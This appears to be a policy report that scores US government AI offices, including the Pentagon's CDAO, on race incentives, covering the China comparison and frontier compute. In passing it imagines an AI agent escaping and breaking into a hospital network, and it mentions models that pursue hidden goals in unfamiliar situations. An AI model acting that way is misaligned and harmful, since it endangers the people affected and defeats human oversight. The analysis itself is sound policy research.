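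Splitting an agency also leaves the president in charge of both halves. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, noted after the oil spill that an administration can still favour one agency's goal over the other's, and that agencies with a single goal may get tunnel vision. In April 2026 the Interior Department announced that it would recombine the offshore leasing and safety bureaus, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces New Agency Unifying BOEM and BSEE* (2026). In July senior Democrats asked Congress's watchdog to investigate whether the merger could weaken oversight.

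A dual mandate therefore scores 1 on this test, unless one job is so small that nobody in charge depends on it or the two jobs belong to units that can be scored separately. The scorer should also note whether anyone outside the office can stop a deployment, because an office that needs an outside regulator's approval is a safer partner than one that polices itself.

### Won't a fielding office want safe systems anyway?

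People in fielding offices can reasonably reply that soldiers won't use a tool that fails, and that a general whose new system breaks down in an exercise will be criticized for it. So a fielding office has its own reasons to test and may care about reliability more than a distant regulator does. In Biber's terms, reliability and delivery would be complements.

This is often true. It holds when failure is visible and affects the office's own users. If a translation tool produces nonsense, the analysts who rely on it will complain within days, and the office will want to fix it before the next delivery. A fielding office may be an excellent place for safety researchers who want to work on this kind of failure.

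It is much less true when the failure harms somebody else. Users have little reason to complain about a hacking tool that spreads to a hospital in another country, or a targeting system that misidentifies civilians whom nobody counts afterwards. Some harms also come from systems that work as designed. A stolen model is more dangerous the more reliable it is, and a rival has more reason to hurry if American systems work well. Ordinary reliability tests also may not catch a model that behaves as intended in every familiar situation but pursues a different goal in an unfamiliar one.

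Rare failures are a problem even when the office's own side would suffer most. The same Volokh Conspiracy post noted that the spill cost BP far more than any regulatory penalty could have. The company therefore had a strong financial reason to prevent it. NASA likewise launched Challenger with its own astronauts on board, in front of television cameras. When an accident happens once in a hundred launches, managers see many successes and may wrongly conclude that the warnings were exaggerated.

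A fielding office shouldn't get a better score just because it tests its products. A 1 is fair if its tests cover harm to outsiders and rare disasters, its tasks explicitly include that testing, and a bad result has delayed a delivery at least once. An office that tests only whether the tool works for its users stays at 0.

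## Test two: does the office measure itself against China?

Almost every American security office mentions China, so a mention alone is no evidence that the office is racing. A scorer has to look at the role China plays. An office may name China as a source of attacks, theft or misuse that it has to stop, which is a *threat reference*. It may treat China as a counterpart with which it negotiates or exchanges information. Or it may judge its own success by the size of the American lead, which is a *relative yardstick* and the only one of the three that is evidence of racing.

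An official can mix defensive and competitive aims in a single interview. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a television interview on 20 November 2026, after Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he warned that "dangerous" Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks, said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead, and announced that the two presidents wanted humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. He also called the lead the best defence against the Chinese models. If the lead itself is the defence, anything that widens it counts as protection, including releasing a model before the tests are finished, so the word "defence" is not enough to show that a remark is defensive.

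An office told to move faster than "our adversaries" is measuring itself against a rival even if China isn't named. A Pentagon memo on AI uses this wording without naming any adversary.

### If China's laboratories stopped today

When the wording is ambiguous, it helps to ask whether the office's task would shrink, stay the same or grow if every AI laboratory in China stopped work today. The answer differs among three invented offices.

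A counter-theft unit guards American model files against foreign spies. If China stopped developing AI, the unit would probably have less to do, because a stolen model would be worth less to China. Russian spies and criminal gangs would still want the files, so the unit would keep some of its work.

A deployment office puts AI planning tools into military commands, and its head reports how far US forces are ahead of Chinese forces in using them. If China stopped adopting such tools, the office's task would shrink. The reported lead would grow every month even if the office did nothing, and the head would lose the best argument for hurrying.

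A model-testing office checks whether American models help people make weapons or break into computers. If China stopped developing AI, the office's task would stay the same, since a model that gives good advice on growing a pathogen would be just as dangerous. The task might even grow, because companies could no longer refuse a long test on the grounds that a Chinese rival would overtake them.

The counter-theft unit and the deployment office both shrink, though for different reasons, so a second question is needed to tell them apart. Suppose China's laboratories doubled their pace but stole nothing and attacked nobody. The counter-theft unit would have no extra work, but the deployment office would have to speed up. The deployment office measures itself against China, so its work depends on Chinese progress, while the counter-theft unit's work depends on Chinese hostility.

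| Invented office | China's laboratories stop | They double their pace, without theft or attacks | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-theft unit | Task shrinks, as there are fewer likely thieves | No change | Threat reference |
| Deployment office that reports its lead | Task shrinks, as there is nobody to beat | Pressure to hurry | Relative yardstick |
| Model-testing office | Task stays the same or grows | Little change | No yardstick |

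An office can do badly on the first test and well on this one. For example, an office that gives clerks software to cut their paperwork has a fielding mission, but it would continue that work whatever China did.

An office gets a 0 if its superiors judge its head mainly by a lead over China or over unnamed adversaries. It gets a 1 if the lead is one goal among several, or if the office must measure the gap but nobody judges it by the result. It gets a 2 if China appears only as a threat or a counterpart, or doesn't appear at all. The ranking of evidence still applies, so one boast about beating China in a speech shouldn't outweigh a performance plan based on the number of thefts stopped.

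### Why knowing the gap can be dangerous

Comparing American and Chinese models could do harm even if the office builds none itself. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a reason to worry, using a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each team has a capability, *c*, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum called µ. Each team also chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.3 runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

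The maximum, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 10, one team is usually so much more capable than the next that the weaker team couldn't catch up even by dropping every precaution. If µ is 0.1, the team that takes the most risk will nearly always win.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the rival. With an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who wins, and with an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

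Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, each knows the other's capability, and µ and enmity are both 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, its score is 0.4, and the other team can beat it with a safety level just under 0.2. That would give the second team nearly a 20 per cent chance of success, which is better than the zero it gets by losing. So the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.3, which raises its score to 0.6. The second team could match that only by dropping every precaution, which would make a disaster certain and gain it nothing. The leader therefore wins, with a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

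In this case, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity were 0.5, the same lead of 0.3 would give a safety level of 0.6.

Now suppose neither team knows anybody's capability, including its own. Cutting precautions raises a team's chance of winning, but makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at a safety level of µ/(*e* × number of teams), or 0.5 here. The table gives the risk of disaster from the paper's formulas, including an intermediate case in which each team knows only its own capability.

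| Two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everybody knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. A team that knows its rival is close behind drops most of its precautions. A team that knows it is far ahead can't make up for that, because safety can't go above 1, so a lead of 1.5 gives no more safety than a lead of 1. Extra competitors also make things worse. With five teams instead of two, the 50 per cent in the first row becomes 80 per cent.

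These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on several assumptions. One is that the winner takes everything. If AI improves through a long series of products, losing one round does little harm, and there is less reason to take risks to win it. The model also assumes that precautions always slow an office down, although testing sometimes helps it deliver.

The assumption about ignorance matters most here. Armstrong and colleagues thought it fitted the AI researchers of 2013, who knew their resources but had little idea how hard the problem was. Laboratories now test their own models constantly, so the practical choice is whether to learn a rival's capability too. Neither choice is safer in every case. Learning the rival's capability raises the risk in the second row and lowers it in the third, where enmity is lower. The paper gives stronger support for keeping enmity low than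 for keeping quiet about the gap.

Its teams also never misjudge each other. Suppose the leader in the example, at 0.9, wrongly believed that its rival was at 0.8. It would think its lead was 0.1, choose a safety level of 0.1 and run a 90 per cent risk of disaster instead of 70 per cent, although the rival hadn't changed.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

American officials overestimated a rival in this way twice in the 1950s. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, according to the usual account, ten new heavy bombers flew past, circled out of sight and returned with eight more, so Western observers counted 28. US intelligence analysts combined such sightings with guesses about factory output and forecast a huge Soviet bomber force. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, they made similar forecasts about intercontinental missiles.

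| | US forecast | What the Soviet Union had |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | About 800 by 1960 | Fewer than 200 in 1960 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 100 in 1960, and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 | 10 to 25 launchers in September 1961 by a revised US estimate, and probably only about four |

The forecasts affected what the US bought. In 1956 Congress gave the Air Force about $900 million more than President Eisenhower had asked for, largely to build bombers faster. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. In February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, but the following month Kennedy asked Congress for more Polaris missile submarines and for the capacity to build Minuteman missiles twice as fast.

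The comparison doesn't explain all of this spending. An enemy would have struggled to find and destroy submarines at sea, so a cautious government might have wanted them even if the Soviet Union had few missiles. Aircraft makers and the members of Congress who represented their workers also wanted orders. But the supposed gap gave all of them an argument for hurrying, and the orders weren't cancelled when the estimate was corrected.

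American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956 and found few bombers. Eisenhower resisted some of the demands for more weapons, but he couldn't publish the photographs without admitting to the flights. Air Force intelligence tended to give the highest estimates of Soviet forces, and the Air Force would operate the bombers and most of the missiles bought in response. A scorer should therefore record who calculates the lead over China that an office reports, because an office that gets money for closing a gap has a reason to find a big one.

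### How far behind is China?

An AI lead is harder to measure than a bomber fleet, which can be counted from photographs of runways, because even the unit of measurement is in dispute. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said after the September summit between Trump and Xi that the US has an advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He gave no figure. Bessent, in his November interview, put China "probably many years behind".

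But Bessent was talking about chips, and a country can be years behind in making chips and only months behind in AI models. Its developers may buy or rent foreign chips, or copy American models, as a US advisory accuses some Chinese firms of doing. The figure in months leaves out any models that either side keeps private, because outsiders can rank only the models they can test. CAISI's evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi have the same limit.

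An official who reports the lead can choose among these measures, and the choice changes how much of the lead caution appears to use up. At the invented Model Security Centre, repairing a security hole took three months, which is nearly half of a seven-month lead but a trivial part of a lead of many years. McGuire's remark may be the most useful of the three for predicting a race, because a government acts on what it believes about the gap. If China thinks it can catch up, it has a reason to try, even if it is wrong.

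### China as a counterpart

The two governments have also been talking about AI risks. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. The first session took place in September, as part of trade talks in the US, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired the session.

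At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, the governments published matching commitments on talks that the White House called the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. In each, the governments promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits, another round in or by November, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

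Much of the detail was still open. A commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, reprinted in the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, listed the questions the two sides needed to settle in November: what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them and what should happen if somebody doesn't. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. He suggested that the channel's technical staff could work through existing AI safety institutions.

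In a speech on 10 November, Bessent also said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the Shenzhen meeting that followed, the two sides reached an understanding that humans should stay involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes it. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it or which operations count as major military actions. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

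The governments set the next round for the 27th of the month, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, and planned another Trump–Xi meeting for the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. At the start of December, the dialogue had a schedule and an agreed plan for an incident channel, but the promise about military AI depended on Bessent's word.

In the race model, talks like these help mainly by lowering enmity. They could also reveal risky information. If one government reports that an AI agent has escaped and broken into a hospital's network, the other learns something about what that agent can do. Triolo made a related point when he said the channel's survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

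An office that measures itself against China should still be scored that way if it also represents the US in talks with China. Bessent runs the talks for the US and wants to preserve the American lead, and he told his interviewer that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. The talks also can't change any office's January score, because the two governments didn't hold their first session until September.

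### Objections to the test

A network defender could fairly object that all defence is relative, since the job is to repair flaws faster than Chinese hackers can exploit them. That comparison with China is a threat reference, because it measures defences against the attacker's abilities, and a wider American lead in AI generally wouldn't count as success. Defence is harder to separate from racing when the best way to find flaws is to use a more capable model than the attacker has. An office that can do its job only if American laboratories stay ahead should get a 1, even if everyone in it thinks of the work as defence.

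People who want a lead for the sake of safety have a stronger objection. A country has to know how far ahead it is to judge how careful it can be, so an office that measures the lead could tell the White House there is time for another round of tests.

That could happen, but it depends on whether the office is allowed to use up the lead. In the worked example, the leader uses its whole lead of 0.3 on precautions. If an office's superiors reward it for a large lead, recommending the same would lower its own figures. A president can also be reluctant to give up a lead. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

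Chinese reactions make it even harder for the US to use its lead to slow down. After Dario Amodei and Sam Altman published new calls for caution on 30 November, Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong opposed slowing AI down. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national AI advisory committee, put development above everything else, according to the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. The experts did favour working with the US on safety, and one of them, Gong Ke, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. But an American official who delays a model should expect the gap to narrow. An office can still earn a 1 if its instructions state in advance how to use the lead, for example by letting testers hold back a release whenever the lead is longer than six months.

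The last objection, that an office which ignores China will have no influence, has a lot of merit. An office that wants to delay an American model will hear that a Chinese company is about to release something just as dangerous, and it needs to know whether that is true. But an office can study Chinese theft and Chinese models, or staff an incident channel, and still pass this test, as long as its superiors don't judge it by the size of America's lead.

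Comparing American and Chinese models is the hard case because the office can't control how others use the comparison. A safety researcher who is asked to help should find out what the office will publish. A report that a particular Chinese model helps people make a pathogen gives officials a danger to deal with, while a ranking of the two countries' models by general ability will probably show one country how far behind it is.

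## Test three: does the office control frontier compute?

AI models need chips for training and then for serving users. An office has frontier compute if it has enough chips to train or serve the most capable models at scale. Such an office can affect an AI race in two ways.

An office with a large AI computer has its own reasons to keep it busy, because AI chips go out of date fast. Nvidia's Rubin chips, due in the second half of 2026, have about five times the performance of the Blackwell chips they replace when running models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026). If the office leaves its computer idle for three months while testers examine a model, it loses a noticeable part of the computer's useful life, and someone in Congress may ask why the computer is unused. Even an office that owns no chips can change how fast others develop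 AI by deciding who gets them.

### Four kinds of control

An office that owns machines may not decide everything that runs on them, so a scorer should count only the hours the office can direct. Lux, an AI machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, where a node is a group of eight chips. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility runs it for the Energy Department, but the chipmaker AMD paid part of the cost. Half the hours go to the Genesis Mission and the other half to AMD and paying customers, so the count for Lux should be about half of what its number of chips suggests.

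Other offices buy access through contracts. When the Energy Department ordered two new machines in October 2025, Oracle also agreed to give the department's researchers immediate use of Nvidia chips that Oracle runs. Many offices that use frontier models pay only for a finished model on someone else's chips, so their control depends on the contract terms, such as whether they may test a new version before staff use it.

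A third group licenses other people's access. The main example is the Commerce Department, which can grant or refuse export licences for advanced chips. The fourth group has no control over frontier compute. One example is the invented Model Security Centre, which has only a few chips for trying out break-ins.

### Use sets the score, size sets the leverage

The next step is to ask what the office does with its control.

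| Kind of control | Testing and securing models | Building and fielding models |
|---|---|---|
| Owning machines | Attack a model to see whether its safeguards hold | Train a planning assistant for commanders |
| Buying access | Let testers block a new version | Set a deadline for putting each new version to use |
| Licensing access | Withhold chips until the buyer can protect them from theft | Approve chips quickly so that American systems spread |

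An office gets a 2 if it has no frontier compute or uses its compute mainly to test and secure models. It gets a 0 if it uses its compute mainly to build or deploy models, and a 1 if it does both or the documents are unclear.

Refusing chips to a rival is harder to classify. It slows the rival down, but it may be meant to widen the American lead, and it gives the rival a reason to make its own chips. An office should get a 2 for such refusals if its rules tie them to a particular harm, such as weapons development or cyberattacks, and a 1 if they don't.

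The number of chips an office has goes in the leverage column and doesn't affect the score. If it affected the score, an office that used 10,000 chips to look for dangerous behaviour in new models would lose as many points as one that used 10,000 chips to train models for the battlefield, and the testing office would lose more points whenever it bought better equipment.

### What the national laboratories have

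The Energy Department's laboratories are the most obvious public owners of large machines. The largest AI machines that the department announced in October 2025 are:

| Machine | Laboratory | AI chips | Position in late 2026 | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice | Argonne, Illinois | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Planned | Unsettled, mostly private investors if Argonne gets its way |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Planned, with delivery promised for 2026 | Shared between the department and companies |
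| Lux | Oak Ridge | Just over 4,000 AMD MI355X | Open to users since 16 November | Shared between the department and AMD |

Three more machines will use newer chips. The department is buying Discovery, due at Oak Ridge in 2028, through competitive procurement, an arrangement closer to ordinary ownership than the one for Lux. ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* lists the other two, Mission and Vision, at Los Alamos.

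Solstice's ownership is not clearly settled. The Department of Energy promised "shared investments and shared computing power" in *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025), but the supercomputing commentator Glenn Lockwood noted that it was unclear who was paying or where the machine would stand. In July 2026 Argonne asked companies how they might build a centre with 100,000 chips, with Nvidia as the main supplier. The first phase would need at least $6 billion of private money within 18 months, according to Smith's *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (2026). The proposed centre is probably Solstice in a new form, since the size, site and supplier match. Partners could reserve capacity, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026), so Argonne might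 host a very large machine and direct only part of its work.

The laboratories also have older machines that can handle AI. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore, ranks second in the world on the Top500 list of supercomputers. That list is a poor guide to AI because it measures speed with the 64-bit numbers that scientific simulations need, while AI training can use much less precise ones. Lux ranks 14th on the list, at 221 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second), but its operators give its training speed as 20,000 petaflops.

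### How long would training take?

A model's training time is the number of calculations divided by the product of the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice.

Companies seldom publish how many calculations they used to train a model, so outsiders have to estimate the number. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, one of the largest published estimates. Newer models may have needed more, in which case the times below would be proportionally longer.

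The Oak Ridge facility lists each of Lux's chips at 5 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, the precision it quotes for training, and a Blackwell chip is about as fast. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so it is reasonable to assume they reach 30 per cent of this speed. Solstice would then do 100,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3, or 1.5 × 10²⁰, calculations a second and finish the run in about 3.3 million seconds, or 39 days.

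Private data centres use many types of chip, so Epoch AI converts their capacity into *H100-equivalents*. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, an older chip. A Blackwell or MI355X counts as about 2.5. The next table puts public and private machines on this scale and applies the same 30 per cent to all of them.

| Machine | H100-equivalents | Power for computing | Time for the Grok 4 run |
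|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | 10,000 | Under 10 MW | 2 years 8 months |
| Equinox (planned) | 25,000 | About 20 MW | 13 months |
| Solstice (planned) | 250,000 | About 200 MW | 39 days |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 820,000 | 1,037 MW | 12 days |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | 1.1 million | 946 MW | 9 days |

The power figures for the private sites come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), and those for the laboratories assume the same power per H100-equivalent as Colossus 2. Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. The chip figures for the private sites are Epoch AI projections for the middle of 2026. Few runs will use a whole site, because companies can divide it among several users and jobs.

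The Solstice estimate depends heavily on the assumed chip speed. The run would take 23 days if the chips achieved 50 per cent of their peak speed, and 58 days if they achieved 20 per cent. Headline speeds can distort the estimate even more. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* reports 2,200 exaflops for Solstice and Equinox together (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops). That is 20 petaflops a chip, which a Blackwell chip reaches only in arithmetic too imprecise for most training. Using that figure would cut the estimate from 39 days to about 10.

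A finished Solstice could therefore train a leading model of 2025 in weeks, though developers also run many experiments before the final run. But if training runs keep growing at their recent rate, the largest could soon use about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, ten times the size of Solstice, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A fixed number of chips is therefore a bad threshold for frontier compute. A better test is whether a machine could complete the largest published run within about three months. Solstice could, but Equinox and Lux could not. The Genesis Mission's half of Lux would need more than five years.

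Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, fills about a terabyte of memory if each parameter takes one byte. One node of Lux has 2.3 terabytes, so the whole machine could run about 500 copies of such a model. Lux is too small to train a frontier model but large enough to run one for many users, so it counts as frontier compute, though its leverage is modest.

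### Most frontier compute is private

Solstice was already behind the private sites when the department announced it in October 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta had the equivalent of 370,000 H100s by then, about 50 per cent more than Solstice would have. The record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Solstice, Equinox and Lux together would have come to less than 2 per cent of that.

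A Chinese official could still reasonably regard Solstice as a large addition to American power. A finished Solstice would have about three times the capacity of the data centre that Huawei built at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Horinger has only about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

On the scoring date, 31 January 2026, none of the three machines was open to users. The Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) gave the energy secretary 90 days to list the computing available to the mission, a deadline that fell in late February. If the test considers only control of frontier compute, nearly every office therefore gets a 2, except perhaps the laboratories and any agency with large secret machines. Even offices that push hard for faster deployment would get a 2 if they rent their compute.

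The test separates offices better if it also covers compute they buy or license for export. The Pentagon's 30-day target for fielding newly released models counts here even though companies own the chips. It leaves a month for testing, while the repair in the Model Security Centre example took three months. An export licence for 100,000 Blackwell chips allows the transfer of as much compute as Solstice would contain, and an official can grant it without building anything.

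A developer with millions of other customers probably won't reorganise its releases to meet one agency's purchasing terms, so those terms may mainly affect how carefully the government itself uses the model. They matter more when the government is a large customer, or when other buyers copy its requirements.

### Don't independent testers need public machines?

If companies own nearly all the frontier compute, outsiders can't easily check what the companies claim about their own models. By this argument, the test should count large public machines in an office's favor.

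The scoring already allows for this, since a machine that mainly serves testers gets a 2 whatever its size. Most tests also need much less compute than training. A single eight-chip node can hold a copy of the trillion-parameter model, and a few hundred chips would let testers question many copies at once. Testers can't buy the model, because its developer has to agree to hand over the files. Studying how dangerous behaviour develops during training takes more compute, but an office that wants 100,000 chips for testing should have to explain why.

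A large public machine may also do little for outside researchers if they can't get time on it. The Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation (2026) warned Argonne that a centre built to the highest specification would still fall short if the access process was "slow, opaque". A scorer should look for reserved hours, like those the Genesis Mission has on Lux. A tenth of Solstice would give testers 10,000 chips, more than twice as many as Lux has. Reserved hours are most useful if the person in charge of fielding models can't cancel them.

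### An office without compute may depend on the companies it judges

An office that owns no chips may still depend on AI developers. If testers have to use a developer's own servers, the developer may see their questions, and it can withdraw access after an embarrassing result. Free computing creates a similar problem. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*, reported in October that companies including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google put $2.4 billion of AI tools and computing credits into the Genesis Mission's consortium. An office that relied on such gifts could still publish a damning report about a donor, but its head would first have to consider whether doing so might reduce next year's computing.

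Owning a large machine doesn't end an office's dependence on the private sector. Argonne, for example, has requested $6 billion of private money. Paying for cloud computing with public funds would help, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all rent out computing, either build frontier models or have close ties to companies that do. Reserved time on a machine controlled by a national laboratory is probably the most independent arrangement, even if the office has to wait in a queue.

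An office with no frontier compute of its own should therefore keep its score of 2 if it pays for the computing it uses or gets it from another public body. A score of 1 is fairer if a company whose models the office judges supplies the computing for free and can withdraw it at will.

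## The Pentagon

The Pentagon has offices with nearly opposite jobs. One has to get AI to soldiers and staff as fast as it can. Another checks whether weapons work before the services buy them in bulk. A few programmes at the research agency DARPA pay scientists to find out how AI systems fail. The table gives scores for these offices and programmes, based on documents dated up to 31 January 2026.

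| Office | Mission | China | Compute | Total | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), now the Super Intelligence Office | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | High |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (the test office) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Low for AI |
| AI assurance programmes at DARPA | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | Low |

The CDAO fails under both the total and the veto, while the other two pass under both. Unfortunately, the CDAO is the only one of the three with much say over how the armed forces use AI.

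### The memo of 9 January 2026

Most of the evidence on the CDAO comes from the AI strategy memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, three days before Hegseth's speech at SpaceX. In the memo, Hegseth ordered seven Pace-Setting Projects, each with a single leader and a six-month deadline for its users to carry out a first demonstration.

| Project | Aim |
|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Pair elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with and against AI |
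| Agent Network | Build AI agents that help manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target |
| Ender's Foundry | Speed up military simulation |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years |
| Project Grant | Replace fixed deterrence with "dynamic pressure" |
| GenAI.mil | Give commercial AI models to three million staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Write a playbook for using AI agents in office work |

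Enterprise Agents probably won't alarm a foreign government, but Agent Network and Open Arsenal are the kind of system a rival would fear or want to match.

*The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) points out that a 2024 directive, which predates Hegseth's arrival, makes the head of the CDAO responsible for "accelerating the adoption" of AI across the department. Hegseth told the CDAO to set metrics for deployment speed and to report on them every month to the deputy secretary and to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The CDAO also ranks other AI projects across the department by "speed and impact", and figures for usage and "mission impact" largely decide which tools keep their funding. The impact figure might reveal a tool that works badly, but Hegseth did not ask for a count of flaws found or releases held back. The CDAO therefore gets a 0 for its mission.

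Hegseth also ordered the CDAO to get the newest commercial models to users within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them. Security approvals in all three services routinely take three to six months, according to Courtney, so meeting the deadline means speeding them up or skipping part of them. Courtney suggests that a shared standard for approvals could save months without weakening the requirements. Each service decides for itself how much evidence is enough, so the Navy's testers don't even have to read the Air Force's results on a similar system.

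Hegseth used a blunter method, a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Michael's office runs the board, so the official who receives the speed reports also controls the waivers.

Hegseth's wording is ambiguous about what the board should clear. He told the department to eliminate "blockers to" data sharing, security approvals, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring, along with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". The word "other" suggests that he counted testing among the policies that inhibit fielding, though read literally, the instruction is to remove obstacles to testing, which would be welcome.

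The sentence most likely to worry safety researchers is also ambiguous. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. In a memo about bureaucracy, it could also mean agreement between offices, and elsewhere in it Hegseth uses "aligned" to mean consistent with White House policy. Whichever he meant, he is telling officials who have doubts about a system to go ahead. But the sentence doesn't prove that the Pentagon weighed the danger of misaligned AI and dismissed it.

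Hegseth gave the department's buyers 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. AI companies usually publish policies that forbid certain uses of their models. Under the new terms, the law would be the only limit on how the department uses them.

### A race with no named rival

Hegseth never mentions China in the memo, but he calls the adoption of military AI a race, tells the armed forces to build on their "lead over our adversaries", and includes "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt" in how success should be measured. The CDAO gets a 0 because this measures success relative to adversaries. It would have gotten a 2 if the score depended only on mentions of China.

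Counting mentions can mislead in the other direction too. Congress named China in the fiscal 2026 defence authorization act, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. The act bans the department from using the Chinese model DeepSeek and, more generally, AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. This mention of China refers to a threat, because the ban aims to keep software that a hostile state might control out of military networks.

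The CDAO could arguably score a 1 instead of a 0, because the 30-day clock starts when a company releases a model, whatever China does. The 0 is based on Hegseth's stated reason for moving quickly, which was to stay ahead. The memo also has a classified annex, which might name a rival or set a different standard.

The CDAO scores 0 on compute because it buys access to frontier models mainly to use them. Hegseth promised to expand the Pentagon's computing, partly through data centres on military land and partly through the national laboratories' Genesis platform, but in January these were still plans.

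### What Congress required

The authorization act became law on 18 December 2025, three weeks before the memo. The Barrier Removal Board can't waive the act's provisions because they are statute.

| Section | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Write a security policy for AI systems, covering threats such as tampering and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) | Mid-June 2026 |
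| 1533 | Set up a team to assess AI models, and write standards for performance, testing, security and ethics | Team by June 2026, standards by June 2027, major systems assessed by 2028 |
| 1535 | Set up a committee to study where advanced AI is heading and what risks it brings | Committee by April 2026, report by 31 January 2027 |

Harper (2025) reported that the committee must also work out how to defend against an adversary's advanced AI. According to Lawfare, another section gives Congress more oversight of autonomous weapons, including access to the Pentagon's legal analysis.

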